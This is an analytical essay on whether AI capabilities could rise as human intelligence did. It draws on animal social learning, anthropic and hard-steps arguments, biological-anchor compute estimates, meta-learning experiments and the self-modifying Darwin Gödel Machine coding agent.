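In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) gave bees a box that opened in two steps, with food only after the second. Bees failed to solve it by themselves. The researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step, yet about a third of the bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that reward. A bumblebee has roughly a million neurons, so at least some learning from others of things too hard to discover alone doesn't need a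 large brain.

If animals fail to invent a skill over a few months, that doesn't prove that no animal could invent it. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an experiment in which captive chimpanzees with no demonstrator eventually discovered all but two of the methods for getting at some food. If wild chimpanzees can reinvent most of their techniques, their traditions may depend less on copying than they appear to.

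In both 2024 experiments, humans designed the problem and trained the first animal to solve it. The learners picked up a skill they had not managed alone, but they didn't improve it and pass on a better version. Other animals may lack enough useful inventions to copy, or they may lose each improvement before they can add the next, but the experiments don't show which.

### Better copying is also a change in minds

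The cultural account is strongest for the last 12,000 years. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, among peoples whose ancestors had lived apart for tens of thousands of years. It's much more likely that they had all inherited the necessary abilities than that their brains all changed in the same way separately. Something other than ability must have held farming back, such as the climate of the last ice age or a lack of knowledge about plants.

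There is also good evidence that young children copy much better than apes do, but weaker evidence that this is their only advantage. The dates from stone tools are reasonable estimates, but an older find could change them. It is plausible but unproven that population size determined how fast knowledge accumulated and that culture drove the growth of the brain.

None of this rules out a change in individual ability, because copying well is itself an individual ability. A learner has to remember a long sequence of steps and work out what each one is for. The apes in the 2007 tests had lived among people for years without absorbing what a toddler absorbs, so being near a rich culture was not enough. The evidence counts against the idea that early humans were already far better than apes at solving problems alone, but a modest improvement in their brains could have allowed knowledge to build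 up.

This partly supports both sides of the AI debate. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that a small change in a mind can eventually have huge consequences. But in humans those consequences took more than half a million years to appear, and much of the delay came from having to build up knowledge that, as Ruthenis points out, an AI would have from the start.

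## How lucky and how costly evolution's search was

Whether humans owe their rise to brains or to culture, evolution produced general intelligence on Earth, and any planets where it failed have no observers. If this success was a rare accident, it shows little about how hard general intelligence is to build. Even if such a search usually succeeds, it may have used far more computation than any AI developer could use.

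### The argument from feasibility

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines a common argument for expecting AI fairly soon. The argument is that a blind process produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it.

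The argument assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce minds like ours. Under "Hard Intelligence", only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does.

Whether our existence favours either possibility depends on what a person can infer from existing at all, which philosophers dispute. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, which the philosopher Bostrom helped develop, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails,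 so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours outcomes with more people in them. Tails is then 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and the two are equally likely afterwards.

The self-sampling assumption supports the objection about luck. All evolved intelligent beings live where evolution succeeded, so our being among them doesn't favour either Hard or Non-hard Intelligence. The self-indication assumption overwhelms the objection, because Non-hard Intelligence would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one.

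Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a rule that avoids this result. They multiply the chance that somebody with your exact memories exists by the chance that you would be that person out of all observers. A larger number of observers raises one chance and lowers the other by the same factor, so the number cancels. This leaves the chance that observers arise anywhere at all:

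1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

*N* is the number of suitable planets, and *q* is the chance that observers arise on any one of them. If *N* is a million, our existence is strong evidence against a *q* far below one in a million, but it hardly distinguishes a *q* of one in a thousand from a *q* close to one. By this rule, odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ are not credible unless the universe is unimaginably large, though much less extreme odds remain possible.

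Whitmire objects to discounting our existence as evidence in this way, according to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026). He says we should judge how likely life on Earth was before it arose, as we would for any other evidence, and that its existence then favours the view that life starts easily. The objection would be stronger if somebody had picked Earth in advance. With enough planets, observers were likely to appear somewhere, and they would find themselves on a planet where life had started.

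### Abilities that evolved more than once

Selection effects guarantee that we find intelligence in our own ancestry but not in other branches of the family tree, so Shulman and Bostrom look there for better evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The crow family's line split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and may rival apes on several tests.

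Several animals, including octopuses and crows, separately evolved complex brains from a worm-like ancestor's simpler nervous system, which suggests that this step didn't require extraordinary luck. But the shared ancestor already had neurons, which may have evolved only once, and its nervous system could have been unusually easy to build on. Octopus and crow brains might also work in ways that don't extend to human-level thinking, as chess programs don't extend to other tasks. No other species has independently reached the human level, and humans have outlasted all other human species. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the lack of a second case is weak evidence of difficulty, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following.

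In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that the evidence from these animals doesn't rule out. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, it may be a hard step from the level of crows and chimpanzees, or the common ancestor may by luck have had a design that could be extended. Only the timing of evolution might help distinguish these possibilities.

### Five locks in an hour

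The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligent life evolved on Earth by luck. Evolution took over four billion years to produce people, a large part of the time for which Earth can support life. Carter saw no reason why the typical time needed to evolve intelligence should match the lifetime of a star. If the typical time were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that it is probably much longer, and that we live on one of the few planets where intelligence evolved in time.

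Carter attributed the delay to a small number of hard steps, evolutionary transitions that are each unlikely to occur within a planet's habitable lifetime. His paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time".

In *The Great Filter* (1998), Hanson gives the example of someone who has one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The table compares the time each lock would normally take with the average time it takes in the rare attempts that open all five.

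| Lock | Normal average time (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The last lock is ten times harder than the fourth, but in successful attempts both take about the same time on average. The same would be true of a lock that normally took a million years. Fossils therefore can't show how hard each hard step was, but they can suggest how many there were, because the steps divide the available time into stretches of similar average length, including the time left at the end.

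Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years, which is roughly a fifth of its total habitable period. If there were *n* hard steps and all of them happened within that period, the chance that they finished with at least a fifth of it left is 0.8^*n*. That is 51% for three steps, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. So several hard steps are plausible, but hundreds are not.

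The fossil record roughly fits this pattern. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five candidates that earlier writers most often suggested: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gaps are only two or three times the shortest. Several hard steps would produce this kind of spacing, but people choosing candidates from a long history may also unintentionally favour events that are evenly spaced.

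### Whether the step from ape to human was hard

Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, whereas our line split from that of chimpanzees only six million years or so ago. This makes the change from ape to human look far too quick to be one. Suppose that reaching an ape's mind was itself a hard step, completed around the time of the split. With five hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years, the chance that the next came within six million years is

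1 − (1 − 6/5,500)⁵

or about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since the split.

The short interval between apes and humans is good evidence against a series of lucky breakthroughs in that period, but weak evidence against a single one. The model measures a hard step from the end of the previous one, so a long wait can end with a brief event. If the previous hard step was the origin of animals, the wait for the next one included hundreds of millions of years of fish, reptiles and early mammals before a lucky change in an ape. Carter counted "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as a hard step, and so, in some form, did every author whom Mills and colleagues surveyed.

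The gradual growth of hominid brains over millions of years is better evidence. It looks more like selection among many small improvements than a long wait for one event. An improbable change in diet or habitat could still have started the process by making larger brains a net advantage. But that would be luck in our ancestors' circumstances, and AI developers would not have to repeat it.

### A history without hard steps

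Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. An innovation that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving. For example, more than a billion years ago, complex cells captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into permanent parts of themselves. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have learned about them. A successful innovator can also stop others from evolving the same innovation by taking up all the available space.

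Mills and colleagues attribute the long delay before humans evolved to the slow build-up of oxygen in the air. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live permanently in a place, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Humans could not have evolved earlier, even if intelligence was easy to produce. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they suggest testing their own model on distant planets. If oxygen-rich air turns out to be common on old Earth-like worlds, the early steps were probably not hard.

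Their argument removes Carter's main reason for thinking that evolution was slow before 400 million years ago. It applies less to the time since, when oxygen was plentiful and large animals lived on land for hundreds of millions of years without developing technology. The rise of oxygen might also have been improbable, in which case the luck would have been in geology rather than biology. That would be good news for AI, because software doesn't need the atmosphere to change.

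By contrast, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) that two steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, were inherently hard. A code and its reader are each useless without the other. The problem is especially awkward in cells, because genes contain the instructions for building the machinery that reads them. Code and reader had to become workable together, and most paths to that point would have failed. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that language posed a similar problem. If they are right, language may have been the one hard step that the timing allows since the apes. Language models have learned to use language from human writing, so their developers didn't need evolution's luck to get past that step.

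### The price of repeating evolution

If evolution wasn't especially lucky, developers could in principle get the same result by imitating it on a computer. In a 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation this would take. The report compares the computation needed to train a powerful AI with several quantities from biology. Epoch AI, a research organisation, defines one of these, the evolution anchor, as all the computation that evolution has performed since the first neurons.

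Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. Tiny animals have always vastly outnumbered large ones, so she assumes that the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode, a microscopic worm, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Together they performed about 10²⁵ operations a second. She multiplies this by 10¹⁶ seconds, her rounded figure for about a billion years:

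10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

(Seven billion human brains, at her figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, perform almost as many operations a second as all those worms.)

Sempere objects that a simulation would have to include the animals' surroundings as well as their nervous systems, which could require more computation. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered this, and they think a simplified world designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. They also think an animal's abilities could be tested without simulating its whole life. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt use thermodynamics to suggest a somewhat lower upper bound of 1.79 × 10⁴⁰.

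All these figures are far beyond present training runs. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. Cotra's figure is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large. If the computation in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, closing the gap would take

ln(2 × 10¹⁴) / ln 5 ≈ 20 years

This is only an illustration. Later models may have used more than Grok 4, but a run ten times as large would shorten the wait by only about a year and a half. More importantly, growth is very unlikely to continue at this rate for so long. At 10¹² operations per joule, roughly what recent AI chips achieve, 10⁴¹ operations would take more energy than humanity would use in 100 million years at today's rate.

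Engineers would not have to copy evolution's waste, however. Much of natural selection went toward traits such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they can't tell which. The table applies these reductions to Cotra's estimate and shows the effect of a low chance of success. If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a million, a developer would need about a million attempts on average.

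| Assumption | Operations needed | Years of fivefold growth from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One planet in a million succeeds | 10⁴⁷ | 29 |
| Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ | 20 |
| Engineers save 5 orders of magnitude | 10³⁶ | 13 |
| Engineers save 10 orders of magnitude | 10³¹ | 6 |
| Engineers save 25 orders of magnitude | 10¹⁶ | Already passed |

Cotra treats her figure as an upper bound, but the top row shows that this is right only if a single run of evolution would probably succeed. The savings in computation matter even more, and nobody knows how large they would be.

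The answer also depends on whether training an AI corresponds to evolution or to one person's lifetime. Cotra's lifetime anchor counts only the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, which is about 10⁹ seconds and comes to 10²⁴ operations. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many. The evolution estimate is 10¹⁷ times larger than the lifetime estimate, and current training runs fall between the two.

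### Whether evolution's costs apply to engineers

Yudkowsky rejects this kind of forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that AI will use computation differently from brains or evolution, so we can't infer how much AI will need from the amount they used. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also recalls that in 1988 Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by about 2010.

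This is a strong objection to using 10⁴¹ to predict a date. It is a weaker objection to using the figure as a rough upper limit, because a better method can only reduce the computation needed. But that limit is so far above the amount of computation anyone can afford to buy that it tells us almost nothing about when AGI might arrive.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo argues that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient and poorly understood things even when a simpler design would serve human purposes almost as well. He therefore rejects the common argument that human-level AI must be far away because the brain has these qualities. Birds' wings flap, change shape in flight and repair themselves, but the Wright brothers flew in 1903 with fixed wings, propellers and an engine with enough power for its weight, long before anyone could build an artificial bird.

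Kokotajlo is right that complexity alone is poor evidence of difficulty, because natural selection doesn't select for designs that engineers can understand. But complexity doesn't show that a simple alternative exists either, and engineers have long failed to reproduce some evolved abilities. For example, nobody has built a machine that can gather raw materials and copy itself as a bacterium does.

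He also takes the history of flight as weak evidence for the lifetime anchor, since planes became practical once engines had enough power for their weight, and computing power may play the same role for AI. Developers had passed 10²⁴ operations by 2023, when GPT-4 came out, but GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs, so having as much computation as a growing brain was not enough with the algorithms of the time.

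## Whether trained networks contain faster learners

Evolution took many generations to produce human brains, but those brains learn far faster than evolution does. If training an AI corresponds to evolution, as Soares suggests, a trained network could likewise contain a learner faster than gradient descent. Since 2016, researchers have shown that training can produce such learners. For AI to rise as humans did, the inner learner would also have to keep improving for a long time without further training, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

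### Five slot machines

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good choices, usually takes a lot of practice. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) note that an AI needed nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master an Atari video game, while a human needed two hours. They blamed the difference on the AI's lack of prior knowledge, and set out to train a network that would learn new tasks quickly.

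One of their tasks uses five slot machines. Each pays either 1 or nothing, with its own fixed chance of paying, and the player has 100 pulls. A good player tries several machines to find out which pays best, but doesn't waste many pulls on poor ones. Training and testing work as follows:

1. A program gives each machine a random chance of paying, between 0 and 1.
2. The network chooses a machine, and the program feeds back whether it paid. The network is recurrent, which means that it carries a set of numbers, its memory, from one pull to the next.
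3. After 100 pulls, the program clears the memory and creates five new machines.
4. After about 2,500 of these games, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the winnings per game. The cycle then repeats up to 1,000 times.
5. When training is over, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on new machines.

A network that always chose the same machine would win about 50 on average, because the machines change every game. Training can raise winnings only by making the network better at finding the best machine. During the tests, the network's memory changes but its weights don't, so any improvement within a game comes from the inner learner.

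The table gives average winnings over 1,000 games for this task and a harder one. Thompson sampling, UCB1 and the Gittins index are methods people designed for such problems. The last row is the expected result for a player who knew the best machine from the start.

| Player | 5 machines, 100 pulls | 50 machines, 500 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.9 | 249.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 74.7 | 427.2 |
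| UCB1 | 78.0 | 457.6 |
| Gittins index | 78.3 | 463.7 |
| Trained network | 78.7 | 438.9 |
| Perfect knowledge | 83.3 | 490.2 |

The network matched the best hand-made method on the first task but did clearly worse on the second. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins player, and it did equally well. This kind of network could therefore implement a better learner than the outer search had found.

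In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a similar network on 20,000 games with two slot machines, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new games. The network beat Thompson sampling and UCB but not the Gittins index. A network that received no information about its winnings did no better than chance, so the first network's success depended on learning during each game.

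The inner learner can also work differently from the algorithm that trained it. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, one of eleven machines pays 5 and nine pay 1. The eleventh never pays more than 1, but the amount it pays reveals which machine pays 5. The network learned to give up a little reward by trying the eleventh machine first, then collect 5 on each of the four remaining pulls. Another network played games in which the payout chances changed, and it gave more weight to recent results in games where they changed often.

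### Where these learners stop

Wang and colleagues found that the inner learner a network develops depends on the tasks it trains on. They trained some networks on pairs of machines whose chances of paying out always added up to one, so a loss on one machine was evidence that the other was more likely to pay out. These networks did worse on pairs with unrelated chances than networks trained on such pairs. But networks trained on easy pairs, where the two machines had very different chances of paying out, also did well on harder pairs, where the chances were similar.

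Duan and colleagues tested how long the improvement lasts. They trained a network to find a target in small mazes, with two attempts at each maze. With its weights frozen, it averaged 52 steps to reach the target on its first attempt at a new maze and 39 on its second. When the researchers allowed five attempts, it averaged 43 steps on the third and 44 on the fourth and fifth. A known maze leaves limited room for improvement, but the network did worse after its second attempt and sometimes seemed to forget where the target was.

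Training on a wider range of tasks can produce a more versatile inner learner. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the development from these experiments to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent. DeepMind trained the agent on a huge variety of tasks in a simulated 3D world, where it adapts to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people do.

### Learning from a prompt

Duan and Wang set out to produce an inner learner, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text. Text contains many small tasks, such as lists in which every line follows the same pattern, and a model predicts the later lines better if it learns the pattern from the earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, treats pre-training as an outer loop and in-context learning as the inner one.

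"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 with no examples of a task in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0, so it already had most of the ability it needed before it saw any examples. On some other tasks it did poorly even with many examples.

In-context learning emerged more gradually than *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests. The paper describes it as a new kind of learning that emerged in models with more than hundreds of billions of weights. But across 42 benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper, the benefit of examples grew as models got larger, and Duan and colleagues' far smaller network had already learned with its weights frozen.

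There are two main accounts of what happens inside the model. In one, pre-training stores knowledge of many topics, and the examples only help the model find the relevant one. In the other, the model runs a learning procedure on the examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue that this procedure resembles gradient descent. Suppose a simple layer starts with weights *W*, and gradient descent then trains it on examples *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. Each example adds a correction *eᵢ*, so the output for a new input *q* becomes

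*Wq* + Σ *eᵢ*(*xᵢ* · *q*)

The dot product *xᵢ* · *q* measures how similar the new input is to each example. In attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier text, each earlier item has a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*. A simplified form of attention gives

Σ *vᵢ*(*kᵢ* · *q*)

This has the same form as the second part of the first expression, so examples in a prompt can act like a temporary change to the weights. Dai and colleagues also found that on real tasks, in-context learning behaved much like further training. But the match is exact only for simplified attention, and similar behaviour doesn't prove the mechanism is the same.

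*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) surveys evidence for both accounts. If a prompt labels cheerful film reviews "negative" and gloomy ones "positive", smaller models often still apply the labels in their usual sense. Large enough models can learn to sort items using labels unrelated to the items' meaning. Retrieval alone can't easily explain this, so large models probably do some real learning from a prompt as well as recalling what they learned in training.

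*Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 could also get better at learning. When the prompt contained a series of similar prediction tasks, GPT-3 did better on the last task than on the first. This is a small case of self-bootstrapping. The paper attributes the improvement to GPT-3 adjusting its expectations to fit the typical values in the tasks. Once those expectations are accurate, adjusting them further can't improve its performance.

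Some models can now take in millions of tokens at once, but a longer prompt doesn't always help. According to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026), models can miss information in the middle of a long text, and earlier studies that tried hundreds of examples sometimes got the best results with fewer. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) says that accuracy often stops rising after a handful of examples, and that models rely heavily on superficial cues, such as formatting or resemblance to one of the examples, and rarely discover the underlying cause of a pattern. To address this, it proposes further pre-training, which uses the outer search to improve the inner learner.

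These results are mostly about learning from worked examples. *Beyond the Black Box* cites a finding that examples don't help models that reason at length before answering. Such a model can still learn within a session from its own earlier steps, for instance by proving a small result and using it in a larger proof. Tests that count worked examples don't measure how much a model can learn this way, so they can't show that learning within a session is tightly limited.

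### When removing the inner learner makes no difference

Pope's evidence that inner learning matters little comes from *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019), which studied a popular method called MAML. In each task, a network is given a few labelled pictures from five categories and then classifies new pictures. The inner loop adjusts the network's starting weights with a few steps of gradient descent on the labelled pictures. The outer loop searches for the starting weights that give the lowest error on the new pictures after this adjustment.

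Good starting weights could make the network easy to change, or they could already contain features, such as detectors for fur or wheels, that suit almost any task. Raghu and colleagues tested these two explanations by removing parts of the inner learning. The last layer is a special case because it matches features to categories, and the categories change with every task. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

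| What the inner loop can change | Accuracy with one picture per category | Accuracy with five |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Only the last layer, during testing | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Only the last layer, during training and testing | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing, during testing | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Nothing, with random untrained features | 32.9% | 43.2% |

The networks did almost as well without inner learning in the earlier layers, so they must have relied on features they already had. Raghu and colleagues think the same is true of many other meta-learning methods. But even the version that changes no weights during testing still uses the labelled examples, because it classifies each new picture by comparing it with them.

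The result is weaker support for Pope than it seems. Pictures of different things have a lot in common, so the outer loop can learn most of what a new image task requires. But it can't learn in advance which slot machine will pay best, and the network that received no information about its winnings did no better than chance. Inner learning matters when tasks differ in ways that earlier training can't cover. This fits Byrnes's point that a system gains less from learning if it already has knowledge of the subject.

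Raghu and colleagues tested mainly two standard image datasets and suggest studying others. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes later work in which BOIL, a method that does change the earlier layers in its inner loop, beat MAML when the test images came from a different dataset. Researchers also built gradient descent into MAML's inner loop, so Raghu's experiment doesn't test whether training can create a new learning procedure, as it did in the slot-machine networks.

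### Learning rules found by machine

In those networks, the learning procedure is hidden in the weights and is hard to use elsewhere. Other researchers search for a learning rule that they can extract and use to train new systems. Byrnes expects people to do the work of finding such a rule, since people invented all the well-known learning algorithms.

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) started with empty computer programs. Each program had three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. The search could fill these parts with any of 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplication and sine. The researchers left out calculus and all ideas from machine learning.

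The evolutionary search picked about ten programs at random from a population of 100 to 1,000, copied the best, made a random change to the copy and deleted the oldest program. Random sampling failed on all but the easiest tasks, because good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹² even for a trivial task. Evolutionary search discovered small neural networks that trained themselves by gradient descent. In further experiments, it improved on them with techniques that people had already invented, such as averaging a network's weights over time.

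Each processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, and experiments typically used 100 to 1,000 processes for five days. At those rates, a search would test 90 billion to 4 trillion programs. Byrnes's argument that learners take too long to run doesn't apply here, because one test took less than a millisecond. Real and colleagues got this speed by shrinking the images to 8 to 256 numbers. The best program still worked on the full images, which have 3,072 numbers each, and on other image sets. This is evidence that a rule found on tiny tasks can transfer to larger ones, although the larger tasks were still simple and the search mostly rediscovered known ideas.

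A search at Google DeepMind later found a reinforcement learning rule that competed with the best hand-made ones (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*; also published in *Nature*). Hand-made rules specify what an agent, the system that acts in a game, should predict, such as its future score. In DiscoRL, the agent also makes predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, uses the agent's predictions and rewards to determine how the agent should change.

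The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a useless learning rule. Many agents use it to learn different games. The outer search then calculates how small changes to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance, and adjusts it to improve that performance. After the search, researchers can use the finished rule to train new agents.

The researchers first discovered a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, says that it beat earlier hand-made rules and gives its Atari score as 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The search had used those same games, so games it had not used are a better test. Oh and colleagues report that, on several benchmarks made up of such games, their rules beat or came close to the best existing methods.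 A second rule, Disco103, came from a larger set of 103 environments, and they say that performance improved as they added more varied ones. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a smaller project, which had already found that a rule learned only on toy tasks could train agents to play Atari games with some success.

*GREMLIN* (2026) reports that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours. The chips could have performed at most about 3 × 10²² operations in that time, less than a ten-thousandth of Epoch's estimate for training Grok 4. Developers could therefore run much larger searches of this kind if they had enough good training environments.

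DiscoRL is an exception to the pattern that people invent learning algorithms, and a stronger one than the 2021 search that Byrnes dismissed for supplying at most 104 bits of a design. But people still wrote the outer search and decided what the rule could take into account. Lehman (2025), in a commentary in *Nature*, says these choices effectively rule out radically different kinds of reinforcement learning, because someone would need a new insight to widen the search. He also doubts that a series of small improvements can lead to boundless innovation. He compares meta-learning with human evolution but doesn't think DiscoRL puts AI on the verge of improving itself without human guidance.

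A discovered rule may also behave oddly in new conditions, and it can be useful long before anyone understands when it will fail. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares Disco103 with a hand-made rule on tasks in which an agent's partners also adapt. Disco103 was more sensitive to the conditions than the hand-made rule, and adjusting its settings made little difference.

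### How close they come to the human case

The table compares Pope's figure for the human brain with the number of steps each artificial inner learner takes per change its outer search makes. A step can be a pull, a token, an example or a weight update, so only very large differences mean much.

| Inner learner | Inner steps per outer change | Where it works | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1.26 billion | Many fields that evolution never selected for | Knowledge passed on through culture |
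| Slot-machine networks | 100 | Similar games | Nothing from one game to the next |
| MAML | 5 | New categories of picture | Nothing from one task to the next |
| GPT-3 | About 2,000 | Many tasks involving text | Nothing, unless someone saves the text |
| AutoML-Zero programs | 1,000 on the simplest tasks | Larger and different images | The program, without what it learned |
| DiscoRL agents | Unclear, but far below the human figure | New games, for the rule | The rule, and any agents that developers save |

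(DiscoRL agents learn for 20 to 200 million steps each, according to *GREMLIN*. The best version of Disco57 took about 600 million steps per game, or only 3 to 30 such lifetimes. That would be too few changes to train a neural network, so the search must have changed the rule many times during each lifetime.)

AutoML-Zero's method is the most like biological evolution, because it makes blind changes and every program has to learn from scratch, but its learners are among the least general. In-context learning comes closest to human learning in range, and nobody had to design the inner learner. A model that reads a million tokens in one session takes about 500 times as many steps as GPT-3 could, which brings it within a factor of about 1,300 of Pope's figure for the brain. Developers achieved this by lengthening sessions over several years, so the ratio rose in stages, whereas Pope's jump requires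 it to appear all at once.

Most of what the artificial learners discover is lost. Searches for learning rules keep the rules they find, but a rule stops changing when the outer search that produced it ends.

The maze experiment suggests that an inner learner keeps improving for about as long as its training rewarded improvement. If that holds generally, developers who want a model to keep learning for months would have to train it on very long tasks, and they would probably see the period of improvement lengthen step by step. Soares could reply that humans can learn things far removed from the tasks that shaped the brain, and that a strong enough inner learner might do the same. Results from a few mazes can't rule that out, but none of these experiments has produced a learner that keeps improving indefinitely once its outer search stops.

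## Whether AI systems now pass their gains on to their successors

No person improves indefinitely, but human knowledge kept growing because people passed it on. Likewise, an AI system doesn't have to improve indefinitely if its successors can start from what it achieved. AI developers have always carried code, data and ideas from one model to the next. More recently, AI systems have begun to produce some of these gains themselves.

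Some of the gains humans kept, such as writing, made it easier to invent other things, so progress sped up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a similar process, in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. A larger role for AI in research doesn't by itself show that this process is happening.

### An agent that rewrites its own tools

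The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. For a real AI agent, such proofs are impossible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on some tasks. Much like a mutation, a change may help or harm, and its effect is unknown until the new version has been tested. Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, was a senior author.

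Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives it instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent can rewrite the program but not the model's weights. Each of the 80 rounds works as follows:

1. The search picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
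2. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The search tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The search found better ways to view and edit files. It also had agents attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best attempt. The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

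| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent found on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent found on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, after switching to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet result is the most relevant because the search on SWE-bench had used an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tools that the earlier model wrote for itself were even more useful to its successor.

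Picking the highest-scoring of many agents selects partly for luck. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks that the search used for scoring, but 30.7% of the full test.

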